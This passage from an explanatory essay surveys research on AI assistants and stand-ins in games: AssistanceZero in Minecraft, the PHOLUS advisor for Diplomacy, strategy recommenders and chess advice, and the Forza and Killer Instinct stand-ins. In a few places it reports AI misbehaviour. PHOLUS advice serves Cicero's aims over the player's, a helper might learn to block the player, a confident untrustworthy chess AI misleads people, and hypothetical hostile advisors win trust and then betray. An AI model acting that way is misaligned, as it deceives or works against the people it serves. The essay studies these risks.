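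Mistakes are even harder to identify in *Civilization*, where players' aims differ more. Leaving a border town unwalled is a blunder if the player forgot about it, but it may be a sensible risk if she was saving her gold for a theatre. An AI that builds the wall while playing in her place acts as if she forgot.

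## Helping to build an unseen design in Minecraft

*Minecraft* players build whatever they like out of cubic blocks, so an assistant can't work from a short list of subtasks like CAPIR's three ghosts. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to help people build houses it had never seen. The program isn't given the design and has to infer it from the blocks the player places and breaks.

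### A reward that only the player knows

They treat the task as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined these games under the name in their title. Like CAPIR's ghost hunts, an assistance game has states S, transition probabilities T and a discount factor γ. It also has the following parts:

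- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the "robot")
- Θ, the set of possible goals, of which the person has one, written θ
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward both receive for their actions in state s
- P₀, the probabilities of the starting states and goals, which both sides know

As in CAPIR, the assistant keeps a belief about the goal and updates it after each of the person's actions. The two try to maximize their expected discounted reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can play its part in an optimal joint strategy using only the current state and its belief.

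An assistant can share a person's reward without copying her desires. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee rather than want a cup itself.

A simpler assistant would first infer the goal and then pursue it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calls this predict-then-act and tests it on a robot arm that helps a person steer a fork to a bite of food. On average, the arm took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough of the person's chosen bite to start helping, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

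This method acts on the whole belief, using the same shortcut as CAPIR. While the target was still uncertain, it turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites. Users reached their food faster, moved the joystick less and preferred this method. When the hand is midway between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the method holds back until it has more evidence. Its advantage was less clear in a gift-wrapping task, where predict-then-act sometimes finished sooner because it could plan faster movements once it was sure of the goal.

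### Counting the edits that remain

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simplified *Minecraft* with a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types, including air. At each step, the player and the assistant can both move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. The designs are houses that people had built for an earlier research project, shrunk where necessary to fit the grid. The researchers estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

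The reward is the number of edits by which the pair's actions bring the building closer to the design:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here d is the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the building into the design, and s′ is the state after both have acted. Suppose the design is a row of three stone blocks and the assistant puts its first block in a position that should stay empty:

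| Action | Edits remaining | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing built yet | 3 | – |
| Player places the first block of the row | 2 | +1 |
| Assistant places a block in the wrong position | 3 | −1 |
| Player breaks it | 2 | +1 |
| Assistant places the second block of the row | 1 | +1 |
| Player places the third | 0 | +1 |

The rewards add up to 3, as they would have without the mistake, because breaking the block earns back the lost point. But the mistake delays the later rewards, which lowers their discounted value. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.95 and one action per step, this sequence is worth 2.62, compared with 2.85 for three correct placements in a row.

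A block is therefore worth placing, on average, if it is more likely than not to belong to the design. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 45% to a cottage, 35% to a barn and 20% to a tower. A wall block that the cottage and the barn share has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A roof block that only the cottage has has an expected reward of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.1. The assistant should build the wall and leave the roof for now. An assistant that committed to the most likely design would start the roof too, and one that waited until it was 90% sure of the design would build nothing. Some work, such as digging a foundation, is useful for nearly every house.

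### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to more reward. A program trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the design, but contributed 0.0% of the house as an assistant that couldn't see the design.

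They blame the noise in the reward. The assistant and the player share the reward, so it also depends on the player's actions, which the assistant hardly controls. A sensible guess about an unknown design will sometimes lose a point, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest lesson is that placing or breaking blocks is usually a mistake, so the assistant learns to do very little of either. PPO has to learn what the player is building and how to help at the same time, from this one noisy signal.

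The researchers improved the assistant a little by removing the network's memory of earlier steps, rewarding the assistant only for its own edits and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own edits could be dangerous, because it might learn to stop the player from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. In a separate test of 21 combinations of settings, the best assistant contributed 7.2% of the house and the worst −14.4%, meaning that it set construction back overall.

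The table gives averages over 1,000 games with a simulated player that imitates people. Each change to PPO is added to the ones above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's edits | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| With reward only for its own edits | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| With the extra signal for block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
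| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when tested | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

### Predicting the house and searching ahead

AssistanceZero learns to predict the design separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires knowing what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game, what happens next also depends on the player's action, and the reward depends on the hidden design, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. It works as follows:

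1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It estimates which of the assistant's actions are promising, how much reward is still to come, what the player will do next and which block type the finished design has at each position.
2. A tree search simulates one of the assistant's actions, along with a player's action drawn from the network's predictions.
3. The search estimates the reward by averaging over the designs that the network considers possible. The player's action is itself evidence about the design, so the search scores it with the probabilities as they stand after she has acted.
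4. The search repeats this, 100 times per decision in training, looking further ahead along the actions that have done well so far or that the network favours. The assistant usually takes the action the search tried most often.
5. After a batch of play, the training program reveals the true designs and adjusts the network so that its predictions come closer to the designs, the player's actions, the rewards and the results of the search.

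The reward is a sum over blocks, so a separate prediction for each position is enough to score an edit, and the network doesn't need to list all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the assistant's lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. Without memory, the assistant could no longer combine clues from different moments, and it contributed −0.6%. The network also tended to memorise the houses it had seen most recently. A penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced this. Without the penalty, the assistant's share fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the margins of error on both figures are about five points.

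### A simulated player who builds like a person

The assistant needs far more practice than people could give it, so it trains with a simulated player who can see the design. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players. Two learned by reinforcement to build houses as efficiently as possible, one using PPO with a term that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational and the other using AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate five people from 18 recorded games, half played alone and half with an experienced helper who couldn't see the design. The last three use piKL, which combines an imitation model with a search for actions that advance the house.

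Prediction error in the table is cross-entropy on games that people played alone, and lower is better.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
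| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two efficient builders work much faster than people but predict people's actions very badly. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 12.23 means the model typically gave a person's action a probability of about five in a million, compared with 14% for a score of 1.98. The imitation models predict people well but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead to situations the recordings don't cover. The piKL models do well on both speed and prediction.

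The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with efficient builders did worst, and those trained with piKL players did best. The researchers chose the piKL player based on all 18 games for the remaining tests.

### Comparison with imitation, and a test with people

Two more assistants follow common ways of building AI helpers. The first resembles the autocomplete tools that programmers use. It learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the design removed, and it acts when it is confident in its prediction. The second started from that model and then learned to imitate the human helper in the recordings, much as developers fine-tune a chatbot on answers that people wrote.

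| Assistant | House completed | Player's edits | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of a helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated player 27% of her edits. Its comparison with the imitator isn't quite even, because the imitator learned from only nine games with a human helper, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps and could check its predictions against the true designs. However, the researchers did try 540 settings for the imitator. They didn't include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage for chatbots, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

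Sixteen people then took part in a study, each building a different house from the test set that they could see in the game as a transparent blueprint. After building it once for practice, they built it four more times: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. Nobody told them who or what was helping.

On a five-point scale, players rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human assistant's at 4.0. They also needed fewer edits with AssistanceZero than alone, though the difference was significant only by a one-sided test at the 5% level. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections impressed them most. When it had built something wrong and the player broke one or two of the blocks, it removed others like them.

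The ratings clearly favour AssistanceZero over the imitator, even with only 16 people. But everyone had already built the house at least once and had the blueprint in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted to build. Players who make up a house as they go would give the assistant less consistent evidence of their goal.

### Other designs and changing plans

The assistant had never seen the test houses, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so it had already learned patterns such as walls usually continuing and roofs usually matching on both sides. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs are jumbles of blocks that nobody would build. If a player started a ship or a statue, the assistant might well misread it, for example by taking the ship's hull for a wall. The assistant also depends on the simulated player behaving like real ones. If that model of people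 is wrong, the assistant can draw wrong conclusions from everything they do.

The goal also has to stay the same, because θ is fixed for the whole game. A player who decides halfway through to add a second floor breaks this assumption. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that change. Its method, GOOD, uses a language model to write possible goals in words and revises their probabilities during a conversation. In three kinds of task, GOOD matched people's preferences better than methods that only read the conversation. However, all three were text-based, and GOOD needs many more calls to the language model.

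A player may not know what she likes until she has tried it. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a post on LessWrong, describes probably the simplest assistance game in which the person is still learning her own preferences. The person suggests one of several actions, the robot takes that action or a different one, and the person then sees how good the result was. Her early suggestions are partly experiments, so an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will misread her.

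The reward is also limited because it counts every block equally, no matter who places it. If a player was looking forward to laying the roof herself, an assistant that lays it for her still earns the full reward. Javdani and colleagues cite research on robot arms in which users often preferred to keep more control. Wanting to do the building oneself is a meta-goal, and the reward can't represent it because it measures only how much of the house is left to build.

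### Building so as to be understood

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, assumes that a player acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a player who knows an assistant is watching may do better to choose moves that make her goal clear.

In their example, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone.

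A robot that expects her to act this way learns from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It uses the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of both, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

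They found the same in simulations of a robot that watches someone cross a map and must then find the valuable areas itself. The robot did better after a demonstration that visited several good areas than after one that went straight to the best area and stayed there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games exactly. In the larger games this method could solve, the simulated human also taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

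The simulated player used to train AssistanceZero plans with a search that assumes the assistant does nothing, so the search does little to encourage moves that reveal the player's goal to the assistant. Any such moves it makes for that purpose must come from the recordings of people.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study when a single action can reveal the goal completely. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one on top and one at the side. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

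Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, and the person wants that shape and places her block at the side. If she were working alone, she would always place it there when building the wide shape, and half the time when building the tall one. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes it. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, again completing the tall shape. She can't get the wide shape with either move, however rational the robot assumes she is. This happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below a third.

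The remedy is a robot that models a person who anticipates a simpler robot. The simpler robot reasons as above but sometimes makes mistakes (β = 1). Someone who wants the tall shape then expects 1.76 points if she places her block on top and 1.32 if she places it at the side, where it might mislead the simpler robot. She should choose the top, which leaves the side as a signal for the wide shape. A robot that assumes she reasons this way and chooses very reliably will immediately take a block at the side to mean that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible because the person can always steer it to the shape she wants, whatever it believed at first.

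This requires her to choose very reliably. If the robot assumes β = 1 for her as well, its belief in the wide shape rises only from 20% to 31%, so it still builds the wrong one. At β = 10, that belief rises to 95%.

She also has to be signalling. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and nobody signals. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The robot that looks for signals builds the wrong shape for half of the people who want the tall one, so it is right only 60% of the time. It does better than the ordinary robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape do signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation, without human participants, so the results don't show how many people would signal.

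People and assistants who work together repeatedly have more chances to learn to understand each other. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees information hidden from the assistant, and the assistant sees only her actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what they would have earned with the best rule, chosen in hindsight, for turning the hidden information into a pair of actions.

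The one-round result also requires that each goal have its own signal and that the person lose nothing by signalling. Both conditions can be met with two shapes and two placements, but not in the *Minecraft* game, where about 20,000 actions would have to distinguish 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. Identifying one of that many equally likely designs would take about 93 actions, even if every action were always possible and carried as much information as it could. An assistant needs fewer in practice because houses are regular, but it still has to start helping long before it knows the whole design.

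## Advising a player in Diplomacy

A player can ignore an advisor's mistakes only if she recognises them, which is hard in *Diplomacy*. In this board game, seven players each control a European great power and try to capture more than half of the board's 34 supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate, write their orders in secret and then reveal them all at once. A unit can't drive out a defender without support from another unit, so players depend on promises of help, which the rules don't require anyone to keep. Whether an order is good therefore depends on what the other six players have secretly written.

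### How PHOLUS turns Cicero into an advisor

Cicero is a program from Meta that plays *Diplomacy* and negotiates with the other players in ordinary English. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) describes PHOLUS, an advisor built on Cicero. Cicero uses the position and the player's messages so far to work out the orders it would give and the messages it would send in her place. PHOLUS shows her these as suggestions and recomputes them each time she sends a message. It also takes into account the provisional orders that players in the study entered before they began negotiating.

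In one example, a player controlling Austria plans to seize Serbia and Greece, counting on Italy and Russia to cooperate. PHOLUS suggests a more defensive opening. The player combines the two plans by allying with Italy against Turkey while her unit in Vienna guards against a Russian attack through Galicia.

According to the paper's section on limitations, PHOLUS infers a player's intentions only for its message advice, although the abstract describes its move advice as based on them too. PHOLUS infers them from the orders she has entered, so an intention here is little more than what she plans to do this turn. The move advice consists of the orders that Cicero rates as most valuable. Her messages can change that rating because they are part of the context, but PHOLUS doesn't use them to work out what kind of result she wants.

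PHOLUS therefore has no model of the player's goals or meta-goals, so it can't represent an aim such as allying with Germany and concentrating on Austria. AssistanceZero at least assigns probabilities to what the finished house will look like. Gu and colleagues report that when a player expresses interest in an alliance, PHOLUS may recommend orders that the prospective ally would consider hostile. They suspect that the advice serves Cicero's intentions more than the player's, and they expect it to be less useful to players who would give up some of their own gains for mutual benefit.

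### How much the advice helped

The study covered twelve games with 41 players, who between them played 1,070 turns over 117 hours. Each game had two to five human players, and Cicero also played and won eight of the twelve. The novices had never played and didn't know the rules, while the veterans came from *Diplomacy* websites and tournaments. On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player no advice, message advice, move advice or both.

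They then used a linear regression to estimate how each kind of advice affected the number of supply centres a player gained or lost per turn, allowing for her experience, the power she controlled and how long the game had lasted. No advice had an effect of about −0.05 supply centres. Move advice alone had a slightly positive effect, message advice alone had a negative effect, and both together had the most positive effect. Message advice may have done worse because Cicero chooses moves almost optimally but is still worse than people at communicating, according to earlier research that Gu and colleagues cite.

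An effect of 0.05 per turn adds up to just over one supply centre over the average player's 26 turns. The paper's text gives no margin of error for this or any other effect. If a player's count typically changes by roughly 0.7 per turn, chance alone would typically shift the difference in average change between about 270 turns without advice and 800 with it by 0.05, as much as the effect itself. Turns from the same game also resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. And because the settings changed every turn, a player without advice might still benefit from a position that earlier advice had won her, which would make the advice look less useful than it was.

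Gu and colleagues also conclude that advice lets novices compete with veterans. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, although three or four of the seven usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more supply centres than they had started with. This is encouraging, but five games are very few, and even the average player gains supply centres once players have captured the twelve that belong to nobody at the start.

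Players turned down most of the advice:

| Players | Move advice offered | Accepted | Message advice offered | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

These rates probably understate how much players used the advice, because PHOLUS could replace its suggestions several times in a turn. Players also rewrote suggested messages. PHOLUS once suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that both sides should send a unit there so that neither gets in, and the player asked the same question in slightly different words.

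In the published version of the paper, Gu and colleagues claim that advice can help even players who don't follow it. This could well be true. The Austrian player, for example, may have noticed the danger in Galicia because of the defensive opening they rejected. But the evidence is indirect. The regression compares turns by what PHOLUS offered, and the researchers infer from the low acceptance rates that some of the benefit must have come from advice that players didn't adopt. They write that PHOLUS also helped the veterans, who rejected nearly all of its advice, but they don't estimate its effect on them separately. Comparing turns with rejected advice to turns with no advice wouldn't settle the question either, since players may reject advice mainly when they already have a better plan.

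### Why following advice doesn't show that it fits

Gu and colleagues also measured how closely players' orders matched the advice. Agreement is the share of a player's orders that PHOLUS also recommended. Equivalence is 1 if all of the player's orders match and 0 otherwise. At the start of a turn, novices averaged 80% agreement and 46% equivalence. By the end of the turn, agreement had dropped by 10% and equivalence by 8%. Gu and colleagues take these drops as a sign that novices didn't follow the advice blindly.

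Neither measure shows whether the advice suited the player's aims. Suppose she has five units and wants to keep her alliance with Germany. PHOLUS recommends the orders she had planned for four of them but sends the fifth into German territory. Agreement is 80%, yet the advice would wreck the alliance. Even complete agreement may be weak evidence that the advice suited her aims, because players with different aims can give the same order. One player may hold a fleet in place to protect an ally this turn, while another does so to prepare to betray him on the next. A novice may also copy a recommended order because she doesn't know what else to do.

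The measure for messages has a similar weakness. The researchers converted each message into a diagram of its meaning and scored the overlap between diagrams from 0 to 1, but a player who shared the advisor's intention could score almost the same as one who didn't. One veteran refused a request for the reason PHOLUS had suggested, and her message scored 0.56. A novice who was supposed to warn Turkey about a Russian attack told Turkey about his own plans instead, and his message scored 0.55.

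Some studies of advice-taking measure responses to good and bad advice separately. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses a "switch ratio" as a sign that people trust an AI over their own intuition. It distinguishes warranted trust (trusting the AI when it is right) from overtrust (trusting it when it is wrong). Among participants with no experience of AI, written explanations produced warranted trust in 76.7% of cases and overtrust in 73.3%, so the explanations were persuasive but hardly helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among experienced participants, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so this group accepted less advice but was better at choosing which to accept.

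A game advisor would also need to distinguish orders that help a player win from orders that serve her aims, because the two can conflict. A researcher could ask the player for her aims and planned orders before showing her the advice, then record which orders she changes and whether each change serves those aims.

### Asking for goals and constraints

In *Towards the Design of User-Centric Strategy Recommendation Systems for Collaborative Human-AI Tasks*, Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2023) built an advisor that asks players what they prefer in *Risk*, a board game about conquering territories with troops. Each recommended strategy has six possible goals, each marked as favourable, neutral or unfavourable, and a list of constraints, such as keeping four troops in a country to defend it. They chose this format because AI agents can easily use it as instructions.

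The program asks the player three questions about imaginary situations, each with two possible answers, and uses the answers to choose one of 2³ = 8 strategies. The answers show, for example, whether she plays aggressively or keeps her troops together. Eight strategies can describe players only coarsely, since six goals with three settings each already allow 729 combinations.

Testing whether the recommended strategy suited people was difficult. In one pilot, three participants saw the matching strategy and its opposite one after the other, and rated how well each fitted them on a seven-point scale. The matching strategy averaged 6.3 and its opposite 5.4. When five other people saw the two side by side, the opposite strategy scored higher. The researchers then recruited people with experience of strategy games and asked them to explain their answers before seeing any recommendation. With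 15 such people, the matching strategy averaged 5.2 and its opposite 3.9, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had excluded a sixteenth person, who rated the opposite strategy higher even though he acknowledged that the matching one represented his choices better.

These pilots were tiny, but they suggest that people readily agree that a strategy fits them, especially when they have no other strategy to compare it with. An advisor that asked only "Does this suit you?" would probably get too many positive answers.

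In the main experiment, 60 people each saw one of four selections of strategies: the best match, three similar strategies, three that included an opposing one, or all eight. They rated the single strategy as significantly more usable than the three similar ones. It also scored higher than the other two selections, but not significantly. The selection made no significant difference to their workload or to how intelligent they thought the system was. Participants who felt the recommendations fitted them rated the system as more usable and intelligent, though this doesn't show which opinion came first.

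The experiment didn't compare goals and constraints with other ways of presenting advice. Participants rated the recommendations without playing a game with them. They could watch two turns of a simulation, which the researchers kept short so that a strategy's success wouldn't influence the ratings. The results therefore show which selection people liked, but they don't show which would have helped them in a game.

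Constraints could still stop PHOLUS from advising a player to attack her allies. Suppose its best orders attack her ally Germany and give her a 30% chance of winning, while the best orders that leave Germany alone give her 27%. If she has ruled out attacking Germany, PHOLUS can recommend the second set and show her that sparing Germany lowers her chance of winning by three percentage points. She can then decide whether to keep the constraint. She would have to review such constraints often, since an ally may attack her first.

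### When the best move is bad advice

Even if the advisor knows exactly what the player wants, the strongest move may not help her. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that chess engines often recommend sequences of moves that are too hard for most players to follow. A player who makes the first move of such a sequence may not find the second.

Suppose an attack wins 90% of the time if the player finds the right continuation and 20% if she doesn't. If she finds it half the time, the attack wins 55% of games. A quiet move that wins 65% is better advice, unless the advisor will be there to show her the continuation. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found this pattern in chess, in simulation and with people. When the advisor could step in only rarely, advice that allowed for how people play beat advice based on perfect play,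 particularly for weak and intermediate players. This advantage shrank as the advisor stepped in more often.

PHOLUS gives advice that assumes the player is as skilled as Cicero, but in the study the player might get no advice on the next turn. Players complained that the move advice could be short-sighted in complicated positions and overlooked how allies might work together. An advisor that modelled the player's later orders might have recommended simpler plans.

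### When to follow advice that she can't check

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a chess player's advisor, unlike PHOLUS, might be trying to make her lose. She has one advisor, or "oracle", which is much stronger than she is and is trying to make her either win or lose. She knows the probability of each but not which kind she has. The purpose is to learn how people might handle advice from a future AI that they can't trust and can't fully understand.

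One proposal is to train four programs, together or in stages: a player, an opponent, a friendly advisor and a hostile advisor. Training needs millions of games, so people could take the player's place only afterwards. To measure whether advice has any influence, the experiment would have the player choose a move before hearing any advice, then either keep it or switch to one the advisor proposed.

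The player's simplest policy is to follow advice if she would gain from it on average. If she would gain G from friendly advice and lose L from hostile advice, she should follow it when the probability that the advisor is friendly exceeds L/(G + L). Suppose friendly advice raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points and hostile advice lowers it by 30. She should follow it only if the advisor is more than 60% likely to be friendly. If she has only a 5% chance of winning, hostile advice can lower it by at most 5 points, so the threshold falls to 20%. Miller and colleagues describe this case and consider it useless for their experiment, because a desperate player should follow advice without judging it.

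The same rule works for a well-meaning advisor that may have misread her goal. The probability is then the chance that its advice fits her aims. For example, an order to attack Germany might gain her one supply centre but end an alliance that is worth four centres to her if she wants to keep it. If the advisor has misread her, she ends up three centres worse off, so she should be more than 75% sure that it has understood her before following the order. She can accept a harmless defensive order on much weaker evidence.

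She might also judge the advisor by its record, but this works only in some games. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who opens two of many doors, one after the other, and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly advisor points to the great prize first. A hostile one won't, because that would give away the great prize for a chance to withhold the small one. If she finds the great prize, she can therefore trust the advice about the second door.

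Now suppose that the great prize is worth 10, and that one door hides a trap that takes away 50 but works only if she opens that door second. A hostile advisor will lead her to the prize first and then into the trap, leaving her with −40. No first suggestion can prove that an advisor is friendly, because a hostile one would make the same suggestion. *Diplomacy* players face this problem with each other, since an ally can honestly support a player for years and then attack when her border is undefended.

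People have tried small versions of this in chess. In *Deception Chess*, a game between a player and a chess program, the player had three human advisors, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The player won. He focused on judging the moves rather than the advisors and avoided risky positions. But he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest advisor. That liar had given mostly good advice to win his trust and planned to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. When the honest advisor recommended a queen move that turned out to be a serious mistake, the same liar accidentally saved the player by arguing against it with an invented danger that proved to be real.

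The player's caution also led him to reject a pawn move from the honest advisor that would have simplified the win, because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice. The organiser ran only one more game, in which a beginner short of time captured a rook on a liar's advice and lost, though the honest advisor had called the capture a terrible blunder.

Judging the arguments isn't reliable either. In *AI debate*, an informal test, readers chose between two chess advisors. One reader preferred the weaker move after noticing that the other advisor's argument against it was nonsense. The author admitted that the two moves were close in strength, so the mistake mattered little, but it shows that a bad argument can discredit a good move.

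In a more formal study, *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (Banovic, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that a confident but untrustworthy chess AI could trick people into deferring to it even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one, according to the survey *AI Deception* (2023). A second opinion therefore doesn't protect a player who judges advice by how confident it sounds.

Some players don't try to judge the advice at all. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a person playing *Othello* with an AI assistant. The player's first message was "Where?!" and the next four were "now?". The assistant supplied moves with brief reasons, but the player never asked about those reasons or described the board. The player could do all this without gaining any understanding of the game that would remain once the assistant was gone.

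## Replacing an absent player in racing and fighting games

Developers have released stand-ins for absent players in the racing series *Forza* and in the fighting games *Killer Instinct* and *Tekken 8*, even though a player learns of a stand-in's bad moves only afterwards, too late to reject them as she could an advisor's suggestions. Their task is easier than taking over a *Civilization* match at turn 150, because they mostly play extra matches against other people. The absent player's own game stays where she left it, and a defeat does her little harm.

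### Drivatars that no longer copy their owners

*Forza Horizon 2*, an article on Microsoft's news site Xbox Wire, describes how the older Drivatars worked. The system collected data on how people drove, applied it to the course and its conditions, and steered a car through a virtual controller. Starting with *Forza Motorsport 5*, Microsoft kept the Drivatars on its servers, where they could race against their owners' friends and earn the owners credits for car upgrades. The system also analyzed data from the whole population of drivers, so some of a Drivatar's behavior may have come from people other than its owner.

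These Drivatars were action models. In Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 Interview*, the game's director, Dan Greenawalt, discusses a manoeuvre in which a driver brakes in front of a pursuer. He says the system only needs to detect that, say, 300,000 people in a million do it, and where, without identifying the manoeuvre. It could therefore reproduce the braking without inferring whether the driver wanted to defend her position or annoy the car behind.

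The developers did not want Drivatars to copy everything their owners did. Brian Ekberg, the community manager for *Forza Motorsport*, told the games site Siliconera that a Drivatar stopped recording when its owner turned round and drove into oncoming traffic. *Forza Motorsport 6* added an option to reduce the Drivatars' aggression. It also added wet tracks, and according to GamesRadar+'s *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird*, a Drivatar that had learned a circuit in the dry had not learned how to drive it in the rain.

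In *Forza Motorsport* (2023), Turn 10 stopped making Drivatars copy people's driving. Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI* reports that only the look of a player's cars carries over. Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) explains that the system now runs thousands of simulated laps for each track layout and type of car to find a racing line fast enough to challenge the game's fastest players. The cars still collided or ran off the track in traffic, so Turn 10 made them better opponents by retraining them on several racing lines and letting them blend between those lines.

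The best-known Drivatar in *Forza Horizon 6* (2026), Bowie Knife99, is notorious for knocking other cars off the road. Accounts conflict on whether the game's Drivatars imitate real players. 80 Level's *Aggressive NPC Driver Terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 Players* says they do, while Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System* claims that they borrow only players' names and car designs. The Game Industry Library summary is unsigned, but it fits Turn 10's account of the 2023 system better. If it is right, a car carrying a player's name can ram her friends even though she has never driven that way. The game's developer, Playground Games, has mostly discussed difficulty. Its May 2026 post *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* acknowledged complaints that Drivatars were too fast, and the patch notes in VGC's *Forza Horizon 6 'Series 2' update tweaks opponent behaviour*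 list changes to difficulty and race starts.

### Shadows that need to see every outcome

*Killer Instinct* calls its stand-ins Shadows. The launch announcement, Xbox Wire's *Fear Your Shadow in Killer Instinct*, promises a copy that fights "exactly like you…on your best day" and also makes all your mistakes. The two claims are hard to reconcile. The *Shadow Training Manual, V1.0*, by Derek Neal, a producer and designer on the game, describes the mechanism more soberly because it is meant to help players train a strong Shadow.

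A Shadow's memory consists of the matches its owner chooses to save. It records what she did in each situation and, as far as possible, avoids guessing what she would do in others. If every opponent in her saved matches blocked her overhead attack, the Shadow can repeat what she did after a block, but it has no data on which combo she would use when the attack lands. Neal therefore recommends long, close matches, because an easy win provides little data, especially on defence.

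Owners can't fill the gaps by staging the missing situations. Neal warns that if a player lets a friend hit her so that she can practise interrupting combos, her Shadow will learn to stand around being hit. An owner who wants to see a favourite move often also has to record it many times, because Shadows avoid repeating themselves and each recording counts as a separate option.

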